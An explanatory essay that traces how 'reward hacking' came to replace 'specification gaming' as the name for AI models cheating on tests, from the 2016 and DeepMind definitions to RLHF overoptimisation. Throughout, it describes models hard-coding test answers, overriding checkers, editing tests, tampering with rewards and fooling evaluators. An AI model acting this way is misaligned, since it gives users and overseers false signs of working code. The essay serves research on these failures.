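# Why "reward hacking" displaced "specification gaming" as the name for test cheating by AI models

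## What the two terms refer to when a coding agent cheats on tests

Reward hacking and specification gaming are two names for a common fault in AI systems, where a system scores well on a measure without doing what the people who chose the measure wanted. Dario Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking in 2016. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, promoted "specification gaming" from 2018 as a name for a wider class of behaviour. Many early examples of either came from video games and simulated robots.

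Researchers also use both terms for the behavior of coding agents, which are language models that read and edit files and run commands and tests over many steps. An agent that fails to write a working program can sometimes make the program's tests pass anyway. AI developers and researchers now mostly call this reward hacking.

### A constructed example

The following case is invented, though published experiments contain a counterpart for each part of it. A programmer asks an agent for a function, `count_clashes`, that takes one day's bookings for a meeting room and returns the number of pairs that overlap. There are 50 tests. Each test runs the function on one list of bookings and compares the result with the correct number. The agent can read and run 10 of the tests, and the other 40 are hidden from it. After several failed attempts at a general method, the agent submits this:

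```python
def count_clashes(bookings):
    answers = {
        ((9, 10), (9, 11)): 1,
        ((9, 12), (10, 11), (11, 13)): 2,
        # eight more entries, one per remaining visible test
    }
    return answers.get(tuple(bookings), 0)
```

This function looks the input up in a table and returns 0 if the input is missing. It never compares one booking with another. It passes all 10 visible tests because the table holds their answers. It fails 28 of the 40 hidden tests and passes the other 12 only because they contain no overlapping bookings, so 0 is the right answer.

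This is hard-coding, which means writing code that directly returns the values the tests expect. Special-casing is similar, but the code handles the tested inputs separately instead of solving the general problem. The two often occur together. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, checks for hard-coding by matching values in the submitted code against values in the tests, and for special-casing by finding branches that depend on exactly the inputs the tests use. The lookup table above would trigger both checks.

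Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), the report published with the models on their capabilities, tests and risks, describes a real case. Anthropic's staff asked models for a function that computes integrals and planted an error in the fourth test, setting the expected answer to 0.152621 instead of the correct value of about 0.8427. Claude Opus 4 wrote a sound general method, then added a branch that rescaled the result to 0.152621 whenever the function was given the formula from that test. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, also found a correct solution first, then wrote in fixed answers for all four tests, although only one was failing.

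The agent in the invented case could instead have left the function broken and edited the tests, either by changing an expected 2 to a 0 or by replacing the comparison with a line that always reports success. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave small language models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checked the answer in another. The models could edit both files. After training, one model with 7 billion parameters cheated in 96.3% of its attempts, almost always by overriding the check. A model with 3 billion parameters cheated in 60.7% of its attempts, but did so by changing the puzzle's target number to one it could reach.

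These tricks are possible because tests are a proxy, a measure that is scored in place of the real goal. The goal here is a function that counts clashes in any list of bookings. Fifty tests represent that goal better than ten, but *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that every automatic check remains a proxy for what people want, however good it gets. More tests do not always help. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that were supposed to write their own low-level programs for graphics processors but instead called ready-made library functions. The output was numerically correct, so it would have passed additional tests of the same kind too.

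*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) defines a "reward hacking gap" as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones. For the invented function, the gap is 10/10 − 12/40, or 70 percentage points. The gap is an imperfect measure of cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) ran commercial coding agents on programming problems with some tests held back, then read the suspicious submissions by hand. They found honest solutions that failed one hidden test. They also found three submissions that relied on a shortcut but passed every test, because the hidden tests didn't cover the cases where the shortcut failed.

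### The same code in training, in a benchmark and in a user's project

Suppose first that the agent writes the lookup table during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program called the reward function gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For coding tasks, the reward function can be very short. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints one that runs the tests and returns 1.0 if they pass and 0.0 if they fail or take too long. Researchers call this a verifiable reward because an automatic check computes it without human judgment.

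If the developer puts the 10 visible tests into that reward function, the lookup table gets 1.0, just as an honest solution would, and the update makes lookup tables more likely in future. "Reward" here refers to the number that the program computed and that training used to change the model. The case exactly fits the definition from Khalifa and colleagues, who count an attempt as reward hacking if the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward, which the model never receives, is 0. If the reward function had instead required all 40 hidden tests to pass, the same code would have received 0.0, and training would have discouraged it.

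Real training runs are less clear-cut than this. The Qwen Team reviewed one of their own models' attempts at software tasks and found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of them. Those attempts passed the final check 51.6% of the time, compared with an average of 60.0%. The model may have fallen back on such code when it was already struggling, much like the agent in the invented case.

The same code could also appear on a benchmark, after training is over, when a research group runs the finished model on `count_clashes` to see how good it is. The group records 10 out of 10 in one column and 12 out of 40 in another. Since these scores are not used to update the model, a reinforcement learning engineer would not need to call them rewards.

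Evaluators use the word "reward" anyway. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, used it in the title of *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which reports on evaluation tasks in which models tried to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. The benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026) calls its own score a reward, stating that a step in which the code fails to build "receives a reward of zero". Zhao and colleagues treat the pass rate on the visible tests as the proxy reward of reinforcement learning theory. They have a reasonable case, since their agents run those tests repeatedly and some of their set-ups keep whichever version of the code scores best, so the score steers the search for a solution even though it never alters the model.

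That defence does not cover everything evaluators call reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues count any hard-coding of tests as reward hacking, but in some of their cases Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hard-coded a few answers, still failed the visible tests, and earned no reward. NIST, the US standards agency, avoids this problem by writing that models have been "cheating during evaluations".

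In the third setting, the programmer is at work, and it is hard to find anything that "reward" could refer to. The 10 tests are her own, nobody keeps a score, and the only counterpart to the 40 hidden tests is next week's bookings. The agent reports that all tests pass, she moves on, and later two meetings turn up at the same room.

The word "reward" can still fit if it refers to the model's training. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) describes special-casing in ordinary coding work and attributes it to "reward hacking" during reinforcement learning. On that account, the model was rewarded for the habit in training and kept it afterwards. The explanation is plausible, but a user who sees only a single lookup table in the code cannot check what caused the behaviour.

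The other way is to use the name for the behaviour itself, regardless of where the reward is. The later system card, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, does this in a single table of reward hacking rates that covers training, evaluation and simulated use. For Claude Opus 4, the table gives 15% and 2% in two training environments, 13% on coding problems with hidden tests, and 51% on requests written to look like those of real users. The last figure is not comparable with the others because Anthropic deliberately made the tasks in those simulated requests essentially unsolvable.

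### What counts as the specification

"Specification" also causes problems, though it fits the training case well. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post on DeepMind's website, defines the behaviour as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It includes the reward function and the training environment in the specification. In the training case, the 10 tests and the scoring rule are the literal objective. The lookup table satisfies them completely, but the intended outcome, a working function, is missing.

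In a benchmark, "specification" could mean the written description of the program, the tests, or the scoring rule. Zhao and colleagues use it for the written description, which they keep separate from both sets of tests. According to the written description, `count_clashes` must return the number of overlapping pairs in any list of bookings. The lookup table does not satisfy that description, even literally, so anyone who calls it specification gaming must mean the tests or the scoring rule by "specification".

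*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) takes roughly that approach. It defines gaming as an action that developers or users did not intend and that scores highly under an evaluation function. The lookup table fits this definition. But the definition no longer mentions the literal specification, and it is very close to what other researchers mean by reward hacking.

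Whether "specification gaming" fits the user's project depends on what the programmer typed. If she typed "make the tests pass", the lookup table does precisely that, and the term fits well. If she asked for a function that counts clashes, the agent has not delivered one. Anthropic tried a much more explicit request on its unsolvable tasks, telling models to write a general solution, report any incorrect test, and not hard-code. Claude Opus 4's cheating rate fell from 51% to 19%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7's hardly moved, from 78% to 80%. A model that hard-codes answers after being told not to is disobeying the request, not exploiting a loophole in its wording.

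### What would count as evidence

"Reward hacking" has thus become the usual name in all three settings, though "reward" refers to something definite only in training. One possible explanation is that the name displaced "specification gaming" even though the latter was broader and more accurate. The example gives some reason to doubt that "specification gaming" is the better description, because it fits the lookup table well only if the tests count as the specification.

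When authors who know both terms define the behavior, they usually present one term as the name and the other as an alias. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) has a section headed "Reward Hacking" and mentions specification gaming as another name for it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use "specification gaming" as the name and give "reward hacking" as the alias. They also note that some people use "reward hacking" only for what happens in training, while others use it for the exploitation of any evaluation function. Headings can show an author's preference too, since a heading has room for only one term.

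Zhao and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" and cite DeepMind's post on specification gaming as one of two sources for it. This suggests that they considered the two terms interchangeable, which makes it harder to argue that the terms were rivals.

Two papers can also use the same term but count different things. Gabor and colleagues exclude from reward hacking what they call "heuristic solutions", partial methods that happen to suit many of the tests. On 145 problems with clear requirements, Claude Code hard-coded tests in 2.1% of cases and submitted heuristic solutions in 20.7%. Including heuristic solutions would increase the reported rate of reward hacking roughly tenfold. The gap that Zhao and colleagues compute does not separate heuristic solutions from reward hacking, and it also includes programs whose parts work separately but fail when combined.

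Counts of how often each phrase appears are the most obvious evidence and probably the easiest to misread. A search for "reward hacking" returns papers about simulated robots along with papers about unit tests, and it doesn't show whether an author applied the term only to training or to any evaluation. A rising count also wouldn't prove displacement, which would require that "specification gaming" was once the usual name for test cheating and that authors then stopped using it.

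## The 2016 definition of reward hacking and DeepMind's alternative

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which set out the older term, "reward hacking", gives little support to the view that it began as a narrower label than "specification gaming". The paper is about accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. It proposes five research problems. Two of these, negative side effects and reward hacking, arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective function, the formula or program that scores how well a system is doing.

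### The 2016 definition

A side effect is damage that the objective function ignores. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way. In reward hacking, the objective itself has an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes or cover the mess. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes.

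The paper goes on to explain more fully that designers write "formal rewards or objective functions" to capture an informal intention, and that systems can game them with solutions that are valid "in some literal sense" but miss that intention. This is very close to DeepMind's later definition of specification gaming.

The words "or objective functions" matter because one of the examples involves no reinforcement learning. A genetic algorithm, which varies a population of designs and keeps those that score best, was meant to design a circuit that keeps time, but it produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby PC.

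Amodei and colleagues trace reward hacking to six sources. The first is "partially observed goals". An agent sees only part of the world, so designers reward it for what it perceives, and a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. In theory, some reward function over observations and actions is always equivalent to the true objective, but it is often too complicated to use. The second is "complicated systems", which contain more bugs, any of which might affect the reward. For example, a Super Mario player can in principle exploit bugs to run arbitrary code from inside the game. The third is "abstract rewards", which depend on concepts that a neural network may have to learn, and neural networks make bad mistakes on some carefully chosen inputs.

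The fourth source is Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being good when people use it as a target. The amount of bleach a robot uses may track how much it cleans, but if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Feedback loops can have a similar effect. If an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type, they get more clicks and become even more popular, so clicks are no longer a good measure of which ads are useful.

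The last source is "environmental embedding". Every reward, even the score in a board game, depends on a physical device to compute it, and an agent that can act broadly enough could tamper with that device. Researchers often call this wireheading. If a person helps set the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that person.

Both ways of cheating on `count_clashes` fit this scheme. Code that passes ten tests normally works, but the lookup table passes them without solving the general problem, which is an example of Goodhart's law. An agent that edits the tests is tampering with the device that computes its score. Amodei and colleagues already had tampering in mind in 2016, since they introduce reward hacking as "a generalization of the wireheading problem".

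"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't blame the agent for reward hacking, though the word "hacking" might suggest that it does. The paper says that, from the agent's point of view, a bug in the reward function is part of how the environment works, and exploiting it is a valid strategy. It also rejects the idea that each case reflects an incompetent designer, because general causes like the six above make good objectives hard to write. Some of its proposed remedies change the reward function, for instance by combining several rewards or capping the total, though it notes that a cap would do nothing about the robot that closes its eyes. It also suggests "trip wires", planted weaknesses that an agent with the right values would leave alone. Anthropic's deliberately wrong fourth test works roughly this way.

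A reader could easily take the definition more narrowly than intended, because most of the examples are agents that collect reward and the name has "reward" in it. The definition also covers only cases with some formal objective. Amodei and colleagues do not discuss an instruction in plain English with no score attached.

### CoastRunners and "reward gaming"

In December 2016, OpenAI published an example that DeepMind's researchers would reuse for years. *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's staff assumed that the score would still reflect finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three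 targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

Clark and Amodei attribute the boat's behaviour to a misspecified reward function. They link to *Concrete Problems*, but they never call the behaviour reward hacking, even though Amodei had helped to define the term earlier that year.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, including Victoria Krakovna, called the problem "reward gaming" instead. They built small test environments on a grid, each with two scoring functions. The agent receives the reward function, while a hidden "performance function" measures what the designers want. If the two differ, the paper calls the environment a "specification problem", because the reward is an incomplete specification of the goal.

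One environment is a miniature CoastRunners. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and it can earn as much by moving back and forth over a single tile as by sailing round the track. In another environment, the agent has to water tomato plants and earns reward for each plant that looks watered. It can put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered and earns it the maximum reward while the plants dry out.

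The paper's four specification problems were reward gaming, side effects, interference with an off switch, and misbehaviour when no supervisor was present. DeepMind was therefore already using "specification" to cover several kinds of fault before anyone there promoted "specification gaming".

### Two names at DeepMind in 2018

On 2 April 2018, Krakovna published a list of cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, on her personal blog. She merged several people's existing lists and invited readers to send in more examples. She defined specification gaming as generating a solution that "literally satisfies the stated objective but fails to solve the problem" as the designer intended. She wrote that the category includes reinforcement learning agents hacking the reward function and evolutionary algorithms gaming the fitness function, which is the score that decides which candidates survive.

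That sentence is probably the best support for the view that specification gaming is the broader category, because it lists hacking a reward function alongside a case with no reward. But the radio in the 2016 paper is such a case, an evolutionary algorithm gaming its fitness function, and Amodei and colleagues had already classified it as reward hacking, so their category was about as broad as Krakovna's.

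She admitted that the category was "somewhat vague" and narrowed it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Her use of "hacks" suggests that she did not particularly object to the older vocabulary. Excluding solutions that are merely suboptimal is useful for coding agents, since it resembles the distinction Gabor and colleagues later made between hard-coded tests and heuristic solutions.

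Seven months after the list, other DeepMind researchers made "reward hacking" the general term. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposes training agents with a reward model, a neural network that learns from a user's feedback what the user wants and then supplies the reward. The paper defines reward hacking as an effect that gives the agent more reward than intended "by exploiting loopholes in the process determining the reward", and cites the 2016 paper.

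They put two kinds of loophole under this heading. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function that wrongly gives high reward to undesired behaviour. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. It might corrupt the user's feedback or the observations the reward model receives, or change the code itself.

The distinction matters because the two problems may need different fixes. A better reward model should in principle stop reward gaming, though Leike and colleagues say that whether this will work in practice is one of the biggest open questions. Reward tampering bypasses or changes the reward model, so making the model more accurate may not help, and developers may need more secure software and hardware instead. As an example of gaming, they reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and used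 it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent kept improving according to the reward model, but its actual game score plummeted.

The new boundary also changed the category of at least one earlier example, the bucket in the tomato environment. The 2017 paper classified it as reward gaming, but the 2018 paper lists interference with the reward model's observations under tampering, so the bucket would belong there. Jan Leike was the first author of both papers.

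### The 2020 post

DeepMind published its fullest statement of the alternative in April 2020, in a post on specification gaming by Krakovna and colleagues. By then the collection had reached around 60 examples. Three of the post's nine authors, Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, had also written the 2018 paper that used "reward hacking" as the general term.

The main example involves a robot arm and two Lego blocks. The designers wanted the agent to stack a red block on a blue one, and they rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. One reader asked why the agent did not put the upturned block on the blue one, which would have raised the face further. In reply, Krakovna and colleagues corrected their description. The agent had received a fixed reward once the face was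 above 3 centimetres, so extra height did not increase the reward, and flipping the block was the easier way to get it.

The post then argues that the flipped block is a good sign for a researcher who develops learning algorithms, because an algorithm's job is to achieve whatever objective it receives. It becomes a problem when someone wants the blocks stacked. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this problem to misspecification of the task, "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". They add that better algorithms can make it worse, since a strong one may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

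The post then goes through several ways in which a specification can be wrong. CoastRunners illustrates badly designed reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to the final goal. Shaping is safe if it is "potential-based". This means that the designer assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and, leaving aside discounting of future rewards, pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′. A loop that returns to its starting point then earns Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, and going in circles is pointless. The CoastRunners targets paid out on every circuit. (OpenAI had described the targets as the game's ordinary scoring, not as an aid that someone added for training, so "shaping" is DeepMind's interpretation.)

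The reward for the final outcome can be wrong too. A better Lego reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, and a designer can easily forget one of these conditions. Learning the reward from human feedback avoids writing such a list but has its own loopholes. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object fooled the human evaluator by hovering between the object and the camera.

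Another example is a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. Krakovna and colleagues call this a misspecified task, because the designer made false assumptions about the simulator's physics. They use "task specification" broadly enough to include the simulator, so the term covers behavior that one might otherwise call a simulator bug.

This breadth weakens the argument about fault. If the specification includes the reward, the environment and every unstated assumption about them, any task an agent can game is misspecified more or less by definition. The post also asks whether researchers could design agents that correct a designer's false assumptions instead of exploiting them. If so, part of the solution would lie in the agent's design.

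The last problem is reward tampering, in which a system changes its own specification. This might happen in the real world because any specification has to exist physically, as a program on a computer or as preferences in a person's head. Instead of giving users good directions, a traffic system could nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. A much more advanced system could take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward. Krakovna and colleagues list three challenges in solving specification gaming: capturing the task in a reward function, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain, and avoiding reward tampering.

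A reader of the post asked why the other challenges would remain if designers could capture the human concept of a task perfectly. The reply was that designers would still have to implement the perfect reward function under correct assumptions and stop the agent from tampering with it. The reply added that the post was meant as an accessible introduction for machine learning researchers, and that its categories were not meant as a principled breakdown of the problem.

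The phrase "reward hacking" does not appear in the text of the post. Everitt, Leike and Legg clearly knew the phrase, so the omission was probably deliberate, but the post gives no reason and never compares the phrase with "specification gaming".

### Which term covered more

The table compares the four definitions.

| Date and source | Term | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Amodei and colleagues | Reward hacking | Gaming any formal reward or objective function, including a genetic algorithm's; tampering with the reward | Negative side effects; failures under a correct objective |
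| April 2018, Krakovna | Specification gaming | Gaming any stated objective, such as a reward function or a fitness function | Solutions that are merely suboptimal |
| November 2018, Leike and colleagues | Reward hacking | Reward gaming and reward tampering | Creative solutions that the user wants; failures under a correct reward |
| 2020, Krakovna and colleagues | Specification gaming | Exploiting flaws in rewards, reward models and training environments; tampering with the reward | Novel solutions that the designer wants |

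Most of what the 2020 post describes matches one of the six sources of reward hacking listed in 2016. The hand in front of the camera exploits a partially observed goal, a reward model that generalises badly is an abstract reward, and tampering is environmental embedding. Both terms also require a judgment about what the designer wanted. The 2018 paper and the 2020 post both illustrate this with Move 37, a surprising move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that turned out to be brilliant. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to distinguish such a move from a flipped Lego block.

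DeepMind's researchers did not consistently treat "specification gaming" as the broader term. The March 2021 revision of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) lists reward hacking, reward corruption and specification gaming together and says that all of these consider "the effects of the agent obtaining unintended reward for any reason". It treats only reward tampering as narrower, because that term excludes the gaming of a reward function. Three of the paper's four authors, including Krakovna, had worked on the 2020 post. The remark is made in passing, and a paper about reinforcement learning would naturally describe everything in terms of reward, but this was also an obvious place to mention that specification gaming was the wider category if they thought so.

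*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a later DeepMind post by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), ties specification gaming even more closely to reward. It describes specification gaming as AI systems "exploiting a poor choice of what they are rewarded for". The post contrasts this with goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not carry over as intended. Specification gaming is therefore only one of the ways a system's behaviour can differ from what its designer wanted.

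*What is reward hacking?*, an online explainer, takes the opposite view, that reward hacking is the special case of specification gaming in which the system is a reinforcement learning agent and its objective is a reward function. This fits the narrower definition in the 2018 paper, which requires an agent that receives reward, but it doesn't fit the 2016 definition.

Specification gaming seems slightly broader than the 2016 definition of reward hacking in two respects. One is that it can include side effects, which Amodei and colleagues had made a separate problem. A robot that moves a box but breaks a vase has satisfied its literal objective, so the 2020 definition covers the case if the intended outcome included an unbroken vase.

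The other concerns objectives that exist only in words. The 2020 post opens with King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold and then finds that he cannot eat. The story has no formal reward or objective function, so a definition that requires one would exclude it. A programmer who types a request to a coding agent also states an objective only in words. But nearly all the AI systems in the post are agents that collect reward, so in 2020 only the wording of the definition and the Midas example supported this broader reading.

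## Reward hacking in language-model training, 2022 to early 2025

Reward models, which were central to Leike and colleagues' 2018 proposal, later became an ordinary part of language-model training. Developers then needed a term for a language model earning higher scores from its reward model without giving better answers. Their main alternative to "reward hacking" seems to have been "overoptimisation", not "specification gaming".

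### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts with a language model that can already answer prompts. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict them.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues give the usual formula in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It predicts that a person will prefer answer y₂ to answer y₁ with probability σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when y₂ scores one point higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

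The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. They usually subtract a penalty from the score, r, so that training maximises the average of r minus λ times the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those it gave at the start, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers, and the developers keep the one that the reward model scores highest.

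Both methods look for answers that the reward model rates highly, and some of those ratings are wrong. As the language model drifts, it also writes answers unlike any that people compared, and the reward model is less reliable on these. For example, if the longer answer was usually the better one in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The language model will then write at great length even when a short answer would do. The drift penalty limits this but does not correct the reward model's mistakes.

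### Measuring over-optimisation

Past some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. Measuring this is expensive because people have to keep judging new answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true quality of the answers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised language models against the proxies. They could then check the gold score at any stage.

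One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34, below the original model's average of 0. Results for a single question are noisy, however. From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about potholes, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

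Averaged over many questions, the pattern is much cleaner. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and is back to its starting value at d = α/β. They chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000 and then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted best was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up better. A drift penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the result may depend on the training settings.

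The gold model stands in for people, so the experiment leaves out the mistakes that people make, such as choosing an answer that only looks right. The experiment shows how far a model can exploit the gap between a proxy and whatever labelled the proxy's training data.

Gao and colleagues mostly call this effect overoptimisation, but their discussion of related work describes it as "a special case of specification gaming (also known as reward hacking)". So in 2022 a group at OpenAI used DeepMind's term for the general class and gave the older term, "reward hacking", as an alias. This is some evidence that people who trained language models did not ignore "specification gaming". However, the group used the phrase to relate their work to earlier research, and could have described their experiments without it.

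Some newer methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The title keeps the term "reward model" even though these methods don't use a separate one. Evaluators later used "reward hacking" in a similar way, for cases where no reward was involved.

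"Reward hacking" and "overoptimisation" both remained in use. The reference list of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) includes titles about mitigating "reward hacking" and others about mitigating "overoptimisation", often with similar remedies. A paper on reward hacking is likely to cite others with the phrase in their titles, so the list is not a fair count of how often each name was used. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) has a section on reward-modelling methods for "mitigating reward hacking", which include averaging several reward models and separating an answer's length from its quality. By then, people who trained language models would have needed no explanation of the phrase. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the two names as equivalent.

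### A formal definition under two titles

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. They wanted to know when it is safe to optimise a proxy. Their definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The expected return J(π) of a policy π is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards possibly counting for less. Write J_P for the return under the proxy reward function and J_T for the return under the true one. The two functions are hackable if the set of available policies contains some π and π′ for which

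J_P(π) < J_P(π′) and J_T(π) > J_T(π′).

In other words, switching from policy π to policy π′ improves the proxy score but makes the real outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

For example, suppose an implementation of the function `count_clashes` earns a proxy reward of 1 if it passes all 10 visible tests and 0 otherwise. The share of the 40 hidden tests it passes stands for the true reward. Each of three policies has one program that it always submits.

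| Program submitted | Expected proxy return | Expected true return |
|---|---|---|
| A partial method that misses some overlaps | 0 | 0.75 |
| The lookup table | 1 | 0.30 |
| A correct general method | 1 | 1 |

Switching from the partial method to the lookup table raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 and lowers the true return from 0.75 to 0.30, so this proxy is hackable. The lookup table and the correct method have the same proxy return. This tie is not hacking under the definition, but it means the proxy does not favor the correct method during training.

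Replacing the lookup table with a program that always returns 0 makes the proxy unhackable. The program fails some visible tests, so its proxy return is 0, and it passes the same 12 hidden tests, so its true return is still 0.30. The proxy and the true reward therefore no longer rank any two of the three policies in opposite orders.

The proxy becomes hackable again if the model can choose at random among the same programs. Suppose it submits the correct method a quarter of the time and the program that returns 0 the rest of the time. Its expected proxy return is 0.25, and its expected true return is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.475. The partial method has a lower proxy return, 0, but a higher true return, 0.75.

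Skalse and colleagues prove that proxy rewards are hackable under very general conditions. If every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two gives every policy the same return. Useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies. The proofs cover only finite environments, but language models normally generate text by random sampling, so the result for randomised policies is probably more relevant to them.

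The definition counts a reward as hackable if a bad switch exists, even if training is unlikely to find it, so not every training run ends in reward hacking. The definition is, in the paper's own words, "arguably too strict". It also covers strange cases in which the reward falls while the outcome improves. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if the robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty.

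"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (2022) is less precise in its terminology than in its mathematics. Its introduction mentions the CoastRunners boat, the circuit that became a radio, and universities that reject strong applicants to look more selective, then calls such failures reward hacking "in the context of reinforcement learning". Amodei and colleagues had applied the name to the radio without that restriction. The paper's review of earlier research also uses "specification hacking", which combines the two rival terms, and cites DeepMind's 2020 post for its list of examples.

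The preprint by Skalse and colleagues has "Reward Hacking" in its title, but the NeurIPS machine learning conference lists the paper as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), without giving a reason for the change. The abstract on the conference page still claims the first formal definition of "reward hacking", and the keywords include both phrases. The new title fits the argument oddly, because Leike and colleagues had used "reward gaming" for exploitation that involves no tampering, whereas Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the boundary between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise". They evidently did not regard the choice of name as part of their result.

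Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) cite the definition in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, where they define reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting reward misspecification. Their examples include language models whose text scores very well with a learned reward function but badly with human raters. They also worry that a model could later know enough about its own training to exploit a flaw only when people are unlikely to notice. Penalising the cases that people catch could then teach the model to hack more subtly.

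### Google DeepMind's own use of the term

DeepMind, which had promoted the term "specification gaming", also published work that used "reward hacking". Eisenstein and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and Google Research, put "Reward Hacking" in their subtitle. They give "reward gaming" and "reward over-optimization" as other names for a language model's exploitation of errors in its reward model. They cite DeepMind's 2020 post as earlier work on reward hacking, and their introduction does not place the behaviour in a wider class called specification gaming.

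The experiment tested whether several reward models together are harder to exploit than one. For each task and model size, the researchers trained 25 reward models from five versions of the same network, which differed only in the random seed used for their initial training. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models from different starting versions gave their top score to different answers out of 16 more than half the time, both for summaries and for help with users' questions. A language model tuned to one reward model had therefore learned to produce answers that scored well with that particular network, but not necessarily with the others.

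Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining five reward models helped, especially if the models came from different starting versions, but failed where all five had the same flaw. Summarisers became too brief when rewarded for factual accuracy and too wordy when rewarded for quality, while assistant models overused stock answer formats. The paper calls such habits "reward hacking" and uses "overoptimization" for the gap between one reward model's score and another's. The distinction is sensible because a reader can identify reward hacking in a single answer, whereas over-optimisation shows up only when scores are compared.

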